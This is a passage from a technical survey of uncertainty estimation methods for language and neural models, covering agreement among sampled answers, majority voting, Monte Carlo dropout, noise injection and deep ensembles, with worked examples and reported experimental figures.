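| GPT-4.1 | 89% | 52% | 77% | 48% |

GPT-4.1, which Ding treats as the frontier model of the three, was the most consistent. Its samples reached 80% agreement on 77% of entries, and 48% of those were wrong (95% confidence interval 40% to 56%). Keeping only these entries would have cut the error rate by just four points, from 52%. The same rule cut the error rate of GPT-4.1 mini with chain of thought from 42% to 28%.

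Many of the errors recurred under different prompts. For 28% of the GPQA questions, every student who sampled GPT-4.1 got a confident error. Some of these errors may not be failures of knowledge. Ding suspects that a few GPQA questions are ambiguous or have the wrong answer in the key, and some of the agreement among samples came from an option's position rather than its content. When Ding shuffled the options of 48 questions, GPT-4.1's most frequent answer had the same content in every order for only 56% of them, and GPT-4.1 mini's for 35%.

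The students did not record which versions of the models they used, so Ding repeated the comparison with fixed versions on 48 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1's answers again agreed with each other more than GPT-4.1 mini's, at 89% against 82%, although both models were right on 48% of questions. The sample was too small to confirm the difference in correlation. A further check used ten samples per question from three Claude models. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of questions and was wrong on 36% of those. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was less consistent but more accurate overall, and it was wrong on 20% of the questions where it reached 80% agreement. The main data include no models trained to reason at length before answering, and the figures for those models could be quite different.

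Agreement was more useful for deciding when to stop sampling. In a simulation on the stored samples, a rule that stopped once a consensus formed used 60% fewer samples with no increase in errors.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, studied why samples agree so much on wrong answers. For each question, they used separate runs to estimate how often a model gives each answer. They then simulated independent draws with those frequencies and compared the agreement in simulated and real runs whose most frequent answer was wrong. With the prompt and settings fixed, the simulation reproduced essentially all the agreement seen in five open-weight Qwen and Gemma models. This is expected if each sample is an independent draw from a distribution that peaks at a wrong answer.

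On Ding's data, the simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the observed agreement on GPQA but only 59% to 78% on AIME. Each student's prompt gave the model a somewhat different distribution, and pooling the students combines these distributions into one. When Zhang and colleagues let the preferred answers vary from run to run, the simulated agreement on AIME was more than high enough to match the observed agreement. They also report AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.85 for agreement.

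### When voting helps

Many samples together recover the model's distribution, so a vote over enough of them almost always returns the model's most probable answer. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 40%. Voting raises accuracy on that question to nearly 100% if no wrong answer exceeds 20%, but lowers it to nearly zero if one wrong answer has 45%. An average over many questions can hide these losses. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports results for two small models on 198 hard science problems. Voting lowered accuracy on 57% of the problems for a Qwen model and on 66% for a Llama model, yet average accuracy rose from 34% to 37% for Qwen and from 27% to 31% for Llama.

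Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested whether more sophisticated voting rules do better than a plain majority. They drew 25 samples per question from each of five open models and compared the majority vote with four other rules. Three of these used the models' stated confidence or their predictions of how popular each answer would be. The fourth, called "surprisingly popular", picks the answer that gets more votes than the respondents predicted. It can find the correct answer when a minority of respondents know it and also know that most others will get it wrong.

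The questions all had two possible answers and covered common sense, general facts, expert knowledge and forecasts of events after the models' training data ended. No rule for combining samples consistently beat a single sample. On the factual questions, a majority vote raised the accuracy of GPT-oss-20B from 74% to 80% but left Gemma-3-4B at 61%. On the 35 expert questions, it lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 28% to 25%, a difference well within the margin of error. On the forecasts, every rule performed at chance.

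Denisov-Blanch and colleagues argue that their results do not contradict the earlier successes of self-consistency. They say sampling helps in mathematics and programming because a verifier, such as a proof checker or a test program, can discard wrong candidates. More samples give the verifier more candidates to choose from, but without a verifier they only reinforce the answer the model already tends to give. This explains why methods with a verifier succeed, but it does not explain the gains on GSM8K reported by Wang and colleagues, who used no verifier and only counted answers.

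The number of possible answers is a better explanation. In a maths problem, wrong answers can differ from one another, so the right one may win with well under half the votes. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' data fit this, since even on AIME problems where the vote failed, the most common wrong answer made up only 20% to 63% of the wrong responses. With two options, all wrong responses are the same, so the right answer wins only if its probability exceeds 50%. Their prompts also asked for only a yes or no, which leaves out the written reasoning that self-consistency was designed to use.

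Voting also helps on problems that a program cannot check. *Does Self-Consistency Improve the Recall of Encyclopedic Knowledge?* (2026) divides the questions of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, into those that test symbolic reasoning and those that test recall of knowledge. Self-consistency improved GPT-4o's accuracy on both kinds, reaching 89% overall.

### Clues in the disagreement

Nan and colleagues present evidence that the text accompanying the final answers in sampled responses can help explain a model's uncertainty. In one of their examples, the question is who was prime minister of Canada in 1920. Some responses name Robert Borden and add that he served until July, while others name Arthur Meighen and add that he took office in July. The model evidently has the facts, and the disagreement comes from the phrase "in 1920".

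To automate this kind of diagnosis, Nan and colleagues drew ten responses per question and kept the questions whose answers had high entropy. A second model, OpenAI's o1-mini, attributed the disagreement among responses to an ambiguous question, a gap in knowledge, or both. They then clarified each question and sampled again. If the diagnoses were right, clarification should reduce entropy most for the ambiguous questions. On AmbigQA, a set of questions with several valid answers, Llama3-8B's entropy fell by 37% for questions labelled ambiguous and by 24% for those labelled as knowledge gaps. The ambiguous questions also showed the larger drop when Llama3-8B made the diagnoses itself, so the result does not depend entirely on the stronger model's knowledge. For GPT-3.5 on a set of school science questions, however, the two groups barely differed, with reductions of 28% and 24%.

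In a second experiment, a web search retrieved a passage about the concept that the second model had diagnosed as missing, and the target model answered again with that passage. GPT-4o's accuracy on the uncertain physics questions rose from 30% to 72%, but Llama3-8B's rose only from 28% to 35%. A passage on the topic might have helped even if the diagnosis was wrong, so these gains are weaker evidence that the diagnoses were right.

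These findings are compatible with the limit on repeated sampling. Ambiguity and ignorance can produce the same split between final answers but different explanations, which can help a reader of the full responses tell the two causes apart. The method can't help with confident errors, because it discards every question on which the samples agree. Nan and colleagues had no true labels for the cause of uncertainty, so they could not measure how often the diagnoses were correct. *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (2025) gives reason for caution about such diagnoses. It reports that language models judge the source of uncertainty poorly, tending to call the question ambiguous and seldom admitting a lack of ability.

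### Temperature and post-training

Raising the temperature makes samples agree less often, but it rescales the probabilities without regard to which answer is right. If a model splits its probability 99% to 1% between two single-token answers, temperature 2 makes the split 91% to 9% and raises the entropy from 0.08 to 0.44 bits, but the same answer remains more likely.

In longer responses, temperature affects every token, and small changes early on can lead to a different final answer. Raising the temperature may therefore change which answer wins the vote, but the temperature calculation does not favour correct answers. The winner seldom changes in practice; when Denisov-Blanch and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.7 to 1, the most frequent answer changed in 2.9% of cases.

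Samples may also agree because of how developers train a model after its initial training on text. This post-training often includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards responses that people prefer. Predicting text pushes a model to match the frequencies in its data, as in the coin example, where the loss was lowest at 50%. Rewards work differently. If two answers earn rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$ and the model gives the first with probability $q$, the average reward is

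$$q\,r_1+(1-q)\,r_2=r_2+q\,(r_1-r_2)$$

If $r_1$ is even slightly larger, the average is highest at $q=1$. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the original model, which limits the narrowing, but training still favors it.

Ding considers GPT-4.1's high agreement consistent with post-training raising a model's apparent confidence faster than its accuracy, but does not claim to have identified the cause. Model size is another possible cause. In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) asked open models each multiple-choice question ten times. Models with 2 to 10 billion weights typically answered 50% to 85% of the questions consistently, while models with 50 to 80 billion appeared much more consistent.

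Some narrowing may also occur before post-training. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (Wu and Farnia, 2026) compared short continuations generated by three families of open models with those in the models' own training text. It measured variety as an effective number of distinguishable continuations. For OLMo, this number was 339 in the training text and 297 in the output, even with sampling from the full token probabilities. For Pythia, which has had no RLHF, it fell from 263 to 242. Neither Ding nor Wu and Farnia compared the same model before and after post-training, so their results do not show how much post-training contributes to the narrowing.

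Raising the sampling temperature cannot restore differences in confidence that post-training has removed. Suppose a model originally assigned its most likely answer 60% on one question and 90% on another, each with two possible answers, and post-training moved both to 99%. At temperature 2, both fall to about 91%.

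## Monte Carlo dropout

Monte Carlo dropout turns a single trained network into many slightly different ones by switching off random parts of it, then compares their predictions. This changes the weights that produce the probabilities, while changing the temperature rescales the probabilities of one model. Dropout therefore supplies the different predictions needed to calculate mutual information, without training a second model.

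### Dropout in training and in use

Dropout began as a way to reduce overfitting, which happens when a network memorises its training examples instead of learning patterns that carry over to new ones. At each training step, dropout sets randomly chosen units (the numbers the network computes at each layer) to zero. The choice of units is called a mask, and the chance that a given unit is dropped is the dropout rate. Since any unit may be missing, the others can't depend on it too heavily. In ordinary use after training, the network runs without masks, and its weights are scaled down to compensate for the extra active units.

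Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving the dropout masks on at prediction time. A user runs the same input through the network $T$ times, with a fresh random mask each time, and gets $T$ predictive distributions. Their average serves as the prediction, and their disagreement serves as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes for their plots but found that ten gave a reasonable estimate of the average. The passes can run in parallel.

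In one experiment, they rotated an image of the digit 1 in steps and ran a digit classifier on each of the 12 resulting images with 100 dropout masks. The network labelled the first five images 1, the next two 5 and the last five 7. For images in the middle of the sequence, the probability of the chosen digit could fall almost anywhere between 0 and 1, depending on the mask.

Dropping a unit is equivalent to setting its outgoing weights to zero, so each mask gives the model different weights. Two masks therefore give two predictive distributions, whereas two answers sampled from an ordinary language model come from the same one. For text, the mask has to stay the same throughout an answer. Drawing a new one at every token would average over masks token by token, which, as Malinin and Gales pointed out, defines a different distribution.

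Drawing one answer per dropout mask and pooling the answers is equivalent to sampling from the averaged prediction, so it has the same limit as repeated sampling from one model. Estimating the mutual information requires either the token probabilities under each mask or several answers per mask.

### An example with three masks

Suppose a small network answers "yes" or "no". The logit for "no" is always 0, and the logit for "yes" is the sum of the contributions of three units. On prompt A the units contribute 3, −1 and −2, and on prompt B they contribute 0.2, −0.1 and −0.1. Both sums are zero, so the full network gives "yes" a probability of 50% on both prompts, and repeated sampling cannot tell them apart. Three masks, each dropping one unit, can:

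| | Prompt A: chance of "yes" | Prompt A: entropy | Prompt B: chance of "yes" | Prompt B: entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First unit dropped | 5% | 0.28 bits | 45% | 0.99 bits |
| Second unit dropped | 73% | 0.84 bits | 52% | 1.00 bits |
| Third unit dropped | 88% | 0.53 bits | 52% | 1.00 bits |
| Averaged prediction | 55% | 0.99 bits | 50% | 1.00 bits |

On prompt A, the average entropy of the three predictions is 0.55 bits, so the mutual information is 0.99 − 0.55 = 0.44 bits. On prompt B, the mutual information is 0.004 bits. The 50% on prompt A comes from large contributions that happen to cancel, and removing any of them changes the answer. But this fragility indicates ignorance only if the masked networks are plausible alternatives given the training data.

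### The approximation behind the method

Gal and Ghahramani argue that they are, at least approximately. The posterior over the weights of a large network is too complicated to compute. Variational inference replaces it with a simpler distribution $q(w)$ and adjusts $q$ to bring it as close as possible to the posterior. In dropout, the masks define $q$. If $M$ is the matrix of trained weights in a layer with $K$ inputs, a draw from $q$ is

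$$W = M\,\mathrm{diag}(z_1,\dots,z_K),\qquad z_j=\begin{cases}0 & \text{with probability } r\\ 1 & \text{with probability } 1-r\end{cases}$$

where $r$ is the dropout rate. Each $z_j=0$ wipes out one column of $M$. Training adjusts $M$, while the developer normally fixes $r$ in advance.

The measure of closeness is the KL divergence from $q$ to the posterior. With Bayes' rule, for $N$ training examples, it becomes

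$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(w\mid D)\big)=-\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(y_n\mid x_n,w)\big]+\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(w)\big)+\log p(D)$$

The last term does not depend on $q$, so it does not affect training. The first term is the expected loss on the training data under random masks. Dropout training estimates it without bias by drawing one mask for each example. The middle term keeps $q$ close to the prior $p(w)$, which describes which weights are plausible before seeing any data. For a Gaussian prior, Gal and Ghahramani approximate this term by a penalty on the squared weights, known as weight decay, which most developers already use.

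Ordinary dropout training therefore already minimises an approximation to this divergence, provided that the weight decay matches the prior. The weight decay coefficient in the average loss should shrink in proportion to $1/N$. Gal and Ghahramani conclude that existing dropout networks contain uncertainty information that users had been discarding.

The derivation has a technical flaw. The exact KL divergence between $q$ and the posterior is infinite, because the masks put all of $q$'s probability on isolated points, whereas the posterior is continuous. *Variational Bayesian dropout* (Matthews and Ghahramani, 2018) describes the objective as ill-defined. *Deep Insights*, a chapter of Gal's doctoral thesis, repairs this by restricting the weights to the finitely many values that a computer can represent, which makes the divergence finite and leaves the training gradients unchanged. This justifies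 the training procedure but does not guarantee that the best available $q$ resembles the posterior.

### Spread that comes from the dropout rate

A posterior should narrow as data accumulate. Osband objected in 2016 that the dropout distribution does not, and *Pushing the bounds of dropout* (2018) traces the problem to the fixed dropout rate.

The formulas for linear regression in *Deep Insights* make the problem easy to see with a single weight. Let $y=wx$ plus noise of variance 1, with a standard normal prior on $w$, and let $S=\sum_n x_n^2$. The exact posterior has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{S+1}$, which shrinks with every observation. Dropout training sets $m=\sum_n x_ny_n/(S+1)$, which is also the centre of the exact posterior. But a random mask then returns $m$ with probability $1-r$ and 0 otherwise, so the standard deviations are

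$$\text{exact: } \frac{1}{\sqrt{S+1}}\qquad\qquad \text{dropout: } |m|\sqrt{r(1-r)}$$

Suppose the true weight is 2 and every $x$ is 1. The exact standard deviation is about 0.1 after 100 observations and 0.01 after 10,000. The dropout estimate stays close to 1 at a dropout rate of 0.5, and close to 0.6 at a rate of 0.1, however many observations there are, because it depends almost entirely on the rate and the size of the weight.

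*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) proves a related result for any network. Training minimises an average over the data, so repeating every example a thousand times changes neither that average nor the dropout distribution. A Bayesian who took the copies for new observations would become much more certain. Osband et al. concede that the lemma is somewhat contrived. The lemma also keeps weight decay constant instead of reducing it with $N$, but the single-weight example includes that reduction and its spread still does not vanish.

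Large networks can adapt more easily because training can spread a prediction over many units, so losing a few makes little difference. In one of Gal and Ghahramani's regression tests, dropout rates of 0.1 and 0.2 led to almost the same uncertainty by the end of training. Gal, Hron and Kendall nevertheless call the fixed rate a degeneracy in *Concrete Dropout* (2017). The network has to shrink its weights to reduce the spread of its predictions, but those weights also have to fit the data, so training settles on a compromise.

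Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, also object to the shape of the distribution. With ten weights, the masks allow $2^{10}=1{,}024$ models, each made by setting some of the same trained weights to zero. None of the 1,024 matched the true model in their toy problem, so the distribution gave the true model zero probability. Any finite ensemble has this defect and may still contain models that predict well. Their more serious objection is that the design of dropout determines where these models lie, regardless of how well the data support the alternatives. *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (2026) likewise reports the hypothesis that dropout explores only one region of plausible weights.

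The importance of this limitation varies between experiments. Gal and Ghahramani trained networks on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide and had them predict values well beyond the data. The spread of the sampled predictions grew with distance from the data in networks with ReLU units, but stayed bounded in networks with tanh units.

In *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) fitted curves to 15, 50 or 150 noisy points with a gap in the middle. A Gaussian process and a Bayesian network sampled from its posterior both showed greater uncertainty in the gap and beyond the ends of the data. Dropout at a rate of 0.15 gave roughly the same spread everywhere. In a two-dimensional version, the spread remained constant across a hole in the data even though the errors there were large. Combining dropout networks trained from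 different random starting points restored the greater uncertainty away from the data, but required training several networks. The experiments used small networks on artificial problems, and Djupskås and colleagues say that rejecting the method outright would take further experiments.

### Tuning or learning the rate

The usual reply is that a developer can train networks at several dropout rates and keep the rate whose network assigns the highest probability to held-out outcomes. This takes a lot of computation for large models, especially if each layer has its own rate.

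Gal and colleagues instead learn the rate during training. When $r$ can vary, the middle term of the objective includes $-K\,h(r)$ for each layer, where $h(r)$ is the entropy of a coin with bias $r$. This term favours a rate of 0.5. It is scaled by $1/N$ in the average loss, so its influence fades as data accumulate, and fitting the data can then lower the rate. Gradient training cannot adjust the rate through masks of only zeros and ones, so their method, Concrete dropout, uses mask values between 0 and 1 that are mostly close to 0 or 1.

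*Concrete Dropout* tests its method on a straight line with noise of standard deviation 1. As the data grew from 10 points to 10,000, the learned dropout rates fell from near 0.5 to between 0.2 and 0.4. Epistemic uncertainty also fell, and the estimated noise approached its true value of 1. This answers the objection that the spread cannot respond to data, although rates of 0.2 to 0.4 still seem high after 10,000 observations of a straight line. *Deep Insights* proves that in linear regression the best rate reaches zero with unlimited data. Osband and colleagues reply that there is no guarantee of how fast Concrete dropout approaches the right answer, or how far off it is along the way.

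Learning the dropout rate can also make predictions worse. In one setting in *Deep Insights*, the training objective was better with a rate of 0.5 than with no dropout, but the network without dropout predicted held-out data better.

*Dropout as a Structured Shrinkage Prior* (2018) instead treats the random masks as part of the prior, where a fixed dropout rate is natural. The objection that the posterior fails to narrow then no longer applies. But this does little to make the spread a signal of ignorance, because noise assumed to be part of the prior does not indicate how much the network has learned.

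### Language models trained without dropout

The derivation assumes that the network was trained with the dropout masks it will later use, but many language models were not. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025) notes that no dropout is reported for LLaMA and other recent open models. It also reports that BERT and two Pythia models performed best on every measure when pretrained without dropout, rather than at rates of 0.1 or 0.3.

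Masks applied only after training remove units that the rest of the network has learned to rely on. In *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025) dropped just 1% of the outputs in a language model's upper layers, and its accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, fell from 70.1% to 67.5%. *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference* (2026) found that dropout during use severely reduced the accuracy of 53% of the language models tested, by up to 24 percentage points, and that larger models were no more robust. Disagreement among masked copies may therefore reflect damage from the masks more than gaps in the original model's knowledge.

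One way around this is to fine-tune the model with a low-rank adapter, a small pair of trainable matrices added to the frozen weights, and apply dropout only there. The adapter is then trained with the same kind of masks used at inference. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) includes this method in its benchmark and averages over ten passes. But the masks do not change the pretrained weights, so they cannot represent uncertainty about what those weights contain.

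### Adding noise instead

Liu and colleagues avoid retraining and deletion by adding small random numbers to the activations. For each answer, their method draws one noise vector, with each entry drawn uniformly between 0 and a chosen maximum $\alpha$. It adds this vector at every token to the activations in roughly the top third of the layers, and samples the answer at temperature 0.5. Adding a constant to an activation is approximately the same as changing one of the network's weights (its bias), so each answer comes from a slightly different model. Using the same vector in every layer matters because separate vectors partly cancel out.

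They drew ten answers per question and used the entropy of the final answers to predict whether the most frequent one was wrong. The datasets were GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and TriviaQA, which tests factual recall. Each cell gives the AUROC without noise and then with it:

| Model | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 0.51 → 0.57 | 0.59 → 0.62 | 0.69 → 0.69 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.77 → 0.83 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.77 → 0.78 |
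| Phi-3-mini | 0.66 → 0.73 | 0.75 → 0.77 | 0.82 → 0.82 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.76 → 0.79 | 0.77 → 0.80 | 0.76 → 0.78 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.72 → 0.76 | 0.71 → 0.72 | 0.74 → 0.75 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.77 → 0.79 | 0.68 → 0.69 | 0.73 → 0.75 |

The noise added no noticeable delay and left Llama-2-7B's accuracy on GSM8K essentially unchanged, at 24%. It helped in nearly every case, but the average gain was 0.046 on GSM8K and only 0.011 on TriviaQA, the dataset that most directly tests missing knowledge. Liu and colleagues suggest that the effect of the noise builds up over the steps of a written solution, whereas TriviaQA answers are short. If so, part of the gain comes from detecting fragile reasoning.

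It is less clear whether the extra variation is epistemic. The method pools one answer per noise vector, so its score is the total entropy of the averaged prediction and does not separate the effect of the noise from that of token sampling. Liu and colleagues also ran Llama-2-7B on GSM8K with greedy decoding, so that all the variation came from the noise. Entropy was again higher when the most frequent answer was wrong. Across questions, this entropy had a correlation of 0.58 with the entropy from token sampling alone, so the two scores overlap but are not interchangeable. Every question in the three datasets has one accepted answer, so the tests do not show whether noise can distinguish ignorance from ambiguity.

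The training data do not determine the size of the noise, $\alpha$, just as they do not determine a fixed dropout rate. Liu and colleagues chose $\alpha$ separately for each model and dataset using validation questions with known answers. When they tuned one relative noise level for Llama-3.2-3B across all three datasets, the gain on GSM8K fell from 0.062 to 0.034. A user of the method therefore needs labelled questions similar to their own, and the scores can change if those questions change.

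## Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble is a group of neural networks of the same design, trained separately on the same data from different random starting weights. Dropout and added noise alter a single trained network, usually by an amount the developer sets, whereas the members of a deep ensemble disagree because each learns its own weights during training.

### Training and averaging the members

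Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed the method as an easier alternative to Bayesian neural networks. The developer gives $M$ networks different random starting weights and trains each on the whole dataset, shuffled in a different order. The loss can be the usual one. The networks never interact, so they can train in parallel. At prediction time, the ensemble averages the members' probabilities:

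$$\bar p(y\mid x)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}p(y\mid x,w_m)$$

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measure disagreement by adding up the KL divergences of the members' predictions from this average. Dividing the sum by $M$ gives the mutual information. They recommend five members as a default.

Older ensemble methods often train each member on a bootstrap sample, which is $N$ random draws, with replacement, from the $N$ training examples. The chance that a sample misses a particular example is $(1-1/N)^N$, or about 37% for large $N$, so each member trains on only about 63% of the distinct examples. Bootstrapping made the neural networks worse, and random starting weights and shuffling the data provided enough variety without it.

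On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, the error rate fell from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also trained networks on handwritten digits and showed them letters, for which no digit is correct. Adding networks to the ensemble raised the entropy of the averaged prediction on letters much faster than adding masks to Monte Carlo dropout did. For some letters, Monte Carlo dropout still assigned almost all the probability to one digit.

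### Why separate runs reach different functions

A model with two weights shows how random starting weights can affect the finished model. Suppose it predicts $y=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, and in every training example $x_1$, $x_2$ and $y$ are all the same number. Any weights that add up to 1 then fit the data perfectly. Gradient descent, the standard training method, moves each weight in proportion to its effect on the loss. Since the two inputs are always equal, both weights move by the same amount, and the difference $d=w_1-w_2$ keeps its starting value. Training therefore ends at

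$$w_1=\frac{1+d}{2},\qquad w_2=\frac{1-d}{2}$$

A run that starts with $d=0.6$ ends with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and one that starts with $d=-1$ ends with weights of 0 and 1. The two models agree on every new input with $x_1=x_2$ and disagree only on inputs where the training data do not determine the answer. For $x_1=1$ and $x_2=0$, for example, the first model predicts 0.8 and the second predicts 0.

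Many separate regions of a deep network's weight space have low loss, and the starting weights and the order of the data influence which one a training run reaches. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, examined this with networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The weights of two separate runs were almost completely uncorrelated. Different weights can still compute the same function (swapping two hidden units along with their connections leaves the output unchanged), so they also compared predictions. Separate runs reached similar accuracy but gave different labels to many images, while snapshots from a single run made much more similar predictions.

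They also tested the networks on photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset, which contains none of the CIFAR-10 classes. Disagreement, measured by KL divergence from the average as above, was 0.384 among separate runs. It was 0.153 among snapshots from one run and between 0.034 and 0.155 among models sampled near one solution by three methods. Dropout also produced models close to the network it started from, which helps explain why dropout masks can miss disagreements that separate training exposes.

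Fort and colleagues also varied the starting weights and the data order separately. Both contributed to the disagreement, but the starting weights contributed more. When both were fixed, runs on a graphics processor still differed slightly, while runs on Google's TPU chips were identical.

### The debate over Bayesian inference

In the two-weight example, if each starting weight is an independent draw from a standard normal prior, the trained models in the ensemble are exact draws from the Bayesian posterior, because the data fix the sum of the weights and carry no information about their difference. But the spread of the predictions depends on how widely the starting weights vary. For the input $x_1=1$, $x_2=0$, the predictions have a standard deviation of 0.71. If the starting weights are one-tenth as large, the standard deviation falls to 0.07, although the data are the same and the fit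 is still perfect. Developers normally choose the scale of the starting weights to make training stable, not to express a belief about which weights are plausible.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues call their method non-Bayesian. Bayesian averaging assumes that one of the candidate models is true and shifts weight towards that model as data accumulate. An ensemble weights its members equally throughout. This can work better when none of them is true, because the average may fit the world better than any single member.

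Kirsch draws on work by Wilson and Izmailov to defend the Bayesian reading. On this view, random starting weights provide a range of candidates, the randomness of training adds more variation, and weight decay acts as a prior, so the members are approximate draws from the posterior. Kirsch accepts that the inference is not exact.

Experiments by Fort and colleagues support part of this view. A good approximation to the posterior should cover all the plausible solutions. Deep ensembles take one point from each of several regions, while the common variational methods describe the neighbourhood of one solution. Combining the two gave better results than either alone, which suggests that each misses part of the uncertainty. An ensemble samples each region as often as training ends there, and this frequency need not match the region's posterior probability. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy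 deep learning* reports that fast approximations often differ substantially from reference posteriors computed with slower, more exact methods.

The debate affects how to interpret disagreement among ensemble members. An averaged prediction can be judged by its accuracy and calibration, however it was produced. But mutual information can be treated as the expected benefit of learning the right weights only if the members resemble draws from the posterior.

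### The test under shifted data

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) made the best-known early comparison of deep ensembles with other methods. They trained networks on clean data and tested them on data that differed from it, as often happens after deployment. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they distorted the test photographs in 16 ways, including blur, at five intensities each. The ensemble had ten members, and Monte Carlo dropout averaged predictions from 128 passes.

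The table gives two measures, and lower is better for both. The Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, which is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The Brier scores are medians over the distorted test sets. The calibration errors are upper quartiles, so a quarter of the distorted sets had larger errors.

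| Method | CIFAR-10: Brier score | CIFAR-10: calibration error | ImageNet: Brier score | ImageNet: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.425 | 0.288 | 0.733 | 0.164 |
| Single network with temperature scaling | 0.392 | 0.180 | 0.726 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.349 | 0.174 | 0.754 | 0.109 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.299 | 0.110 | 0.667 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling divides the logits by one number fitted on clean held-out data. It worked well for mild distortions but helped much less with severe ones. The ensemble held up best, and its advantage over dropout was largest under heavy distortion. At the median distortion on CIFAR-10, the two had almost equal calibration errors, 0.037 for the ensemble and 0.034 for dropout. On ImageNet, dropout had a worse Brier score than a single ordinary network.

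The ensemble also did best at classifying newsgroup posts and bacterial DNA. On handwritten digits, however, a variational Bayesian method did better under heavy shift. For predicting ad clicks, dropout overtook the ensemble in Brier score once more than 60% of the categorical inputs were scrambled. Ovadia and colleagues found that five members provided most of the benefit, although results still improved somewhat with up to 50.

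All these measures assess the averaged prediction. They show that averaging separately trained networks gives better probabilities, but not whether disagreement among the networks distinguishes uncertainty due to ignorance from uncertainty due to chance. The networks were also tiny by current standards, and researchers have since questioned whether large networks disagree enough for their disagreement to be useful.

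### Disagreement that averages away

Kirsch starts from a case that can be worked out exactly. Take a large number of trained networks, divide them into groups of equal size, and let each group report only its average prediction. The disagreement among all the networks then splits into two parts:

$$I(y;\text{member})=I(y;\text{group})+I(y;\text{member}\mid\text{group})$$

The first term on the right is the disagreement between group averages, and the second is the disagreement within groups. As the groups grow, each average approaches the same overall average, so the first term goes to zero. Kirsch proves this and calls it "epistemic uncertainty collapse".

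In the earlier coin example, suppose half of all trained networks give heads a probability of 0.99, the other half give 0.01, and we group these networks at random into many ensembles.

| Networks per group | Disagreement between groups | Disagreement within groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 bits | 0 |
| 2 | 0.46 bits | 0.46 bits |
| 4 | 0.21 bits | 0.71 bits |
| 16 | 0.04 bits | 0.87 bits |

With 16 networks per group, the groups appear to give similar predictions, with about a 50% chance of heads, although the networks within each group still give conflicting predictions.

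Kirsch tested this with 24 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. (He describes them as small Wide-ResNets in the text but as ResNet-50s in a figure caption.) He divided them into groups in several ways, from 24 groups of one to two groups of twelve, and ran them on SVHN images of house numbers. As the groups got larger, disagreement between them shrank, and the AUROC for telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs slowly declined. He calls the decline modest, but large enough to separate a leading method from a basic one.

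Part of the shrinkage in this test comes from having fewer groups. With two groups, the average lies halfway between them, so the measured variance is on average half the true variance between groups. With 24 groups, it is on average about 4% too low. A separate toy experiment avoided this problem by fixing the number of groups at ten and raising their size from one network to 64, and disagreement again fell steadily.

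Kirsch's broader hypothesis is that a wide network behaves like a group of smaller ones, because each layer averages over many units. Comparing several wide networks would then mean comparing group averages, which could agree even when the smaller networks within each group disagree. He draws what he calls a speculative connection to the theory of infinitely wide networks, in which, under certain conditions, every random start leads to the same function.

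Kirsch trained ensembles of ten simple networks on handwritten digits. When Kirsch made the hidden layers 128 times wider, accuracy stayed between 98% and 99%, but average disagreement among the networks fell from 0.040 to 0.010 on test digits. On pictures of clothing, which the networks had never seen, it fell from 0.228 to 0.110. Even so, disagreement became slightly better at distinguishing clothing from digits, with the AUROC rising from 0.82 to 0.85. A disagreement threshold tuned to flag unfamiliar images with the narrow networks would therefore miss more of the clothing if applied to the wide ones. A threshold refitted to the wide networks could work as well as before.

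Kirsch also tried to recover the lost disagreement from inside one wide network. He took a trained digit classifier and learned ten masks, each keeping some of the network's weights and removing the rest. The training objective rewarded masks for differing from one another while keeping loss on the training data low. The ten sub-networks disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained networks of the same width. However, their combined entropy was worse at detecting images of clothing than the original network's entropy.

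For pretrained image models, the method needs no masks. These models usually average information from all parts of an image before choosing a label, so Kirsch removed the averaging and treated the predictions from different parts as ensemble members. For ResNet models, the members' disagreement tracked accuracy somewhat better than the original model's entropy, but calibration was worse. After temperature scaling, disagreement kept its advantage only among the less uncertain images.

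These results fit the hypothesis but do not prove it, as Kirsch acknowledges. The digit experiment is particularly weak evidence because the objective rewarded different masks. Some of the recovered disagreement may reflect the strength of that reward, just as the spread in Monte Carlo dropout reflects the dropout rate.

### What the variance of an ensemble measures

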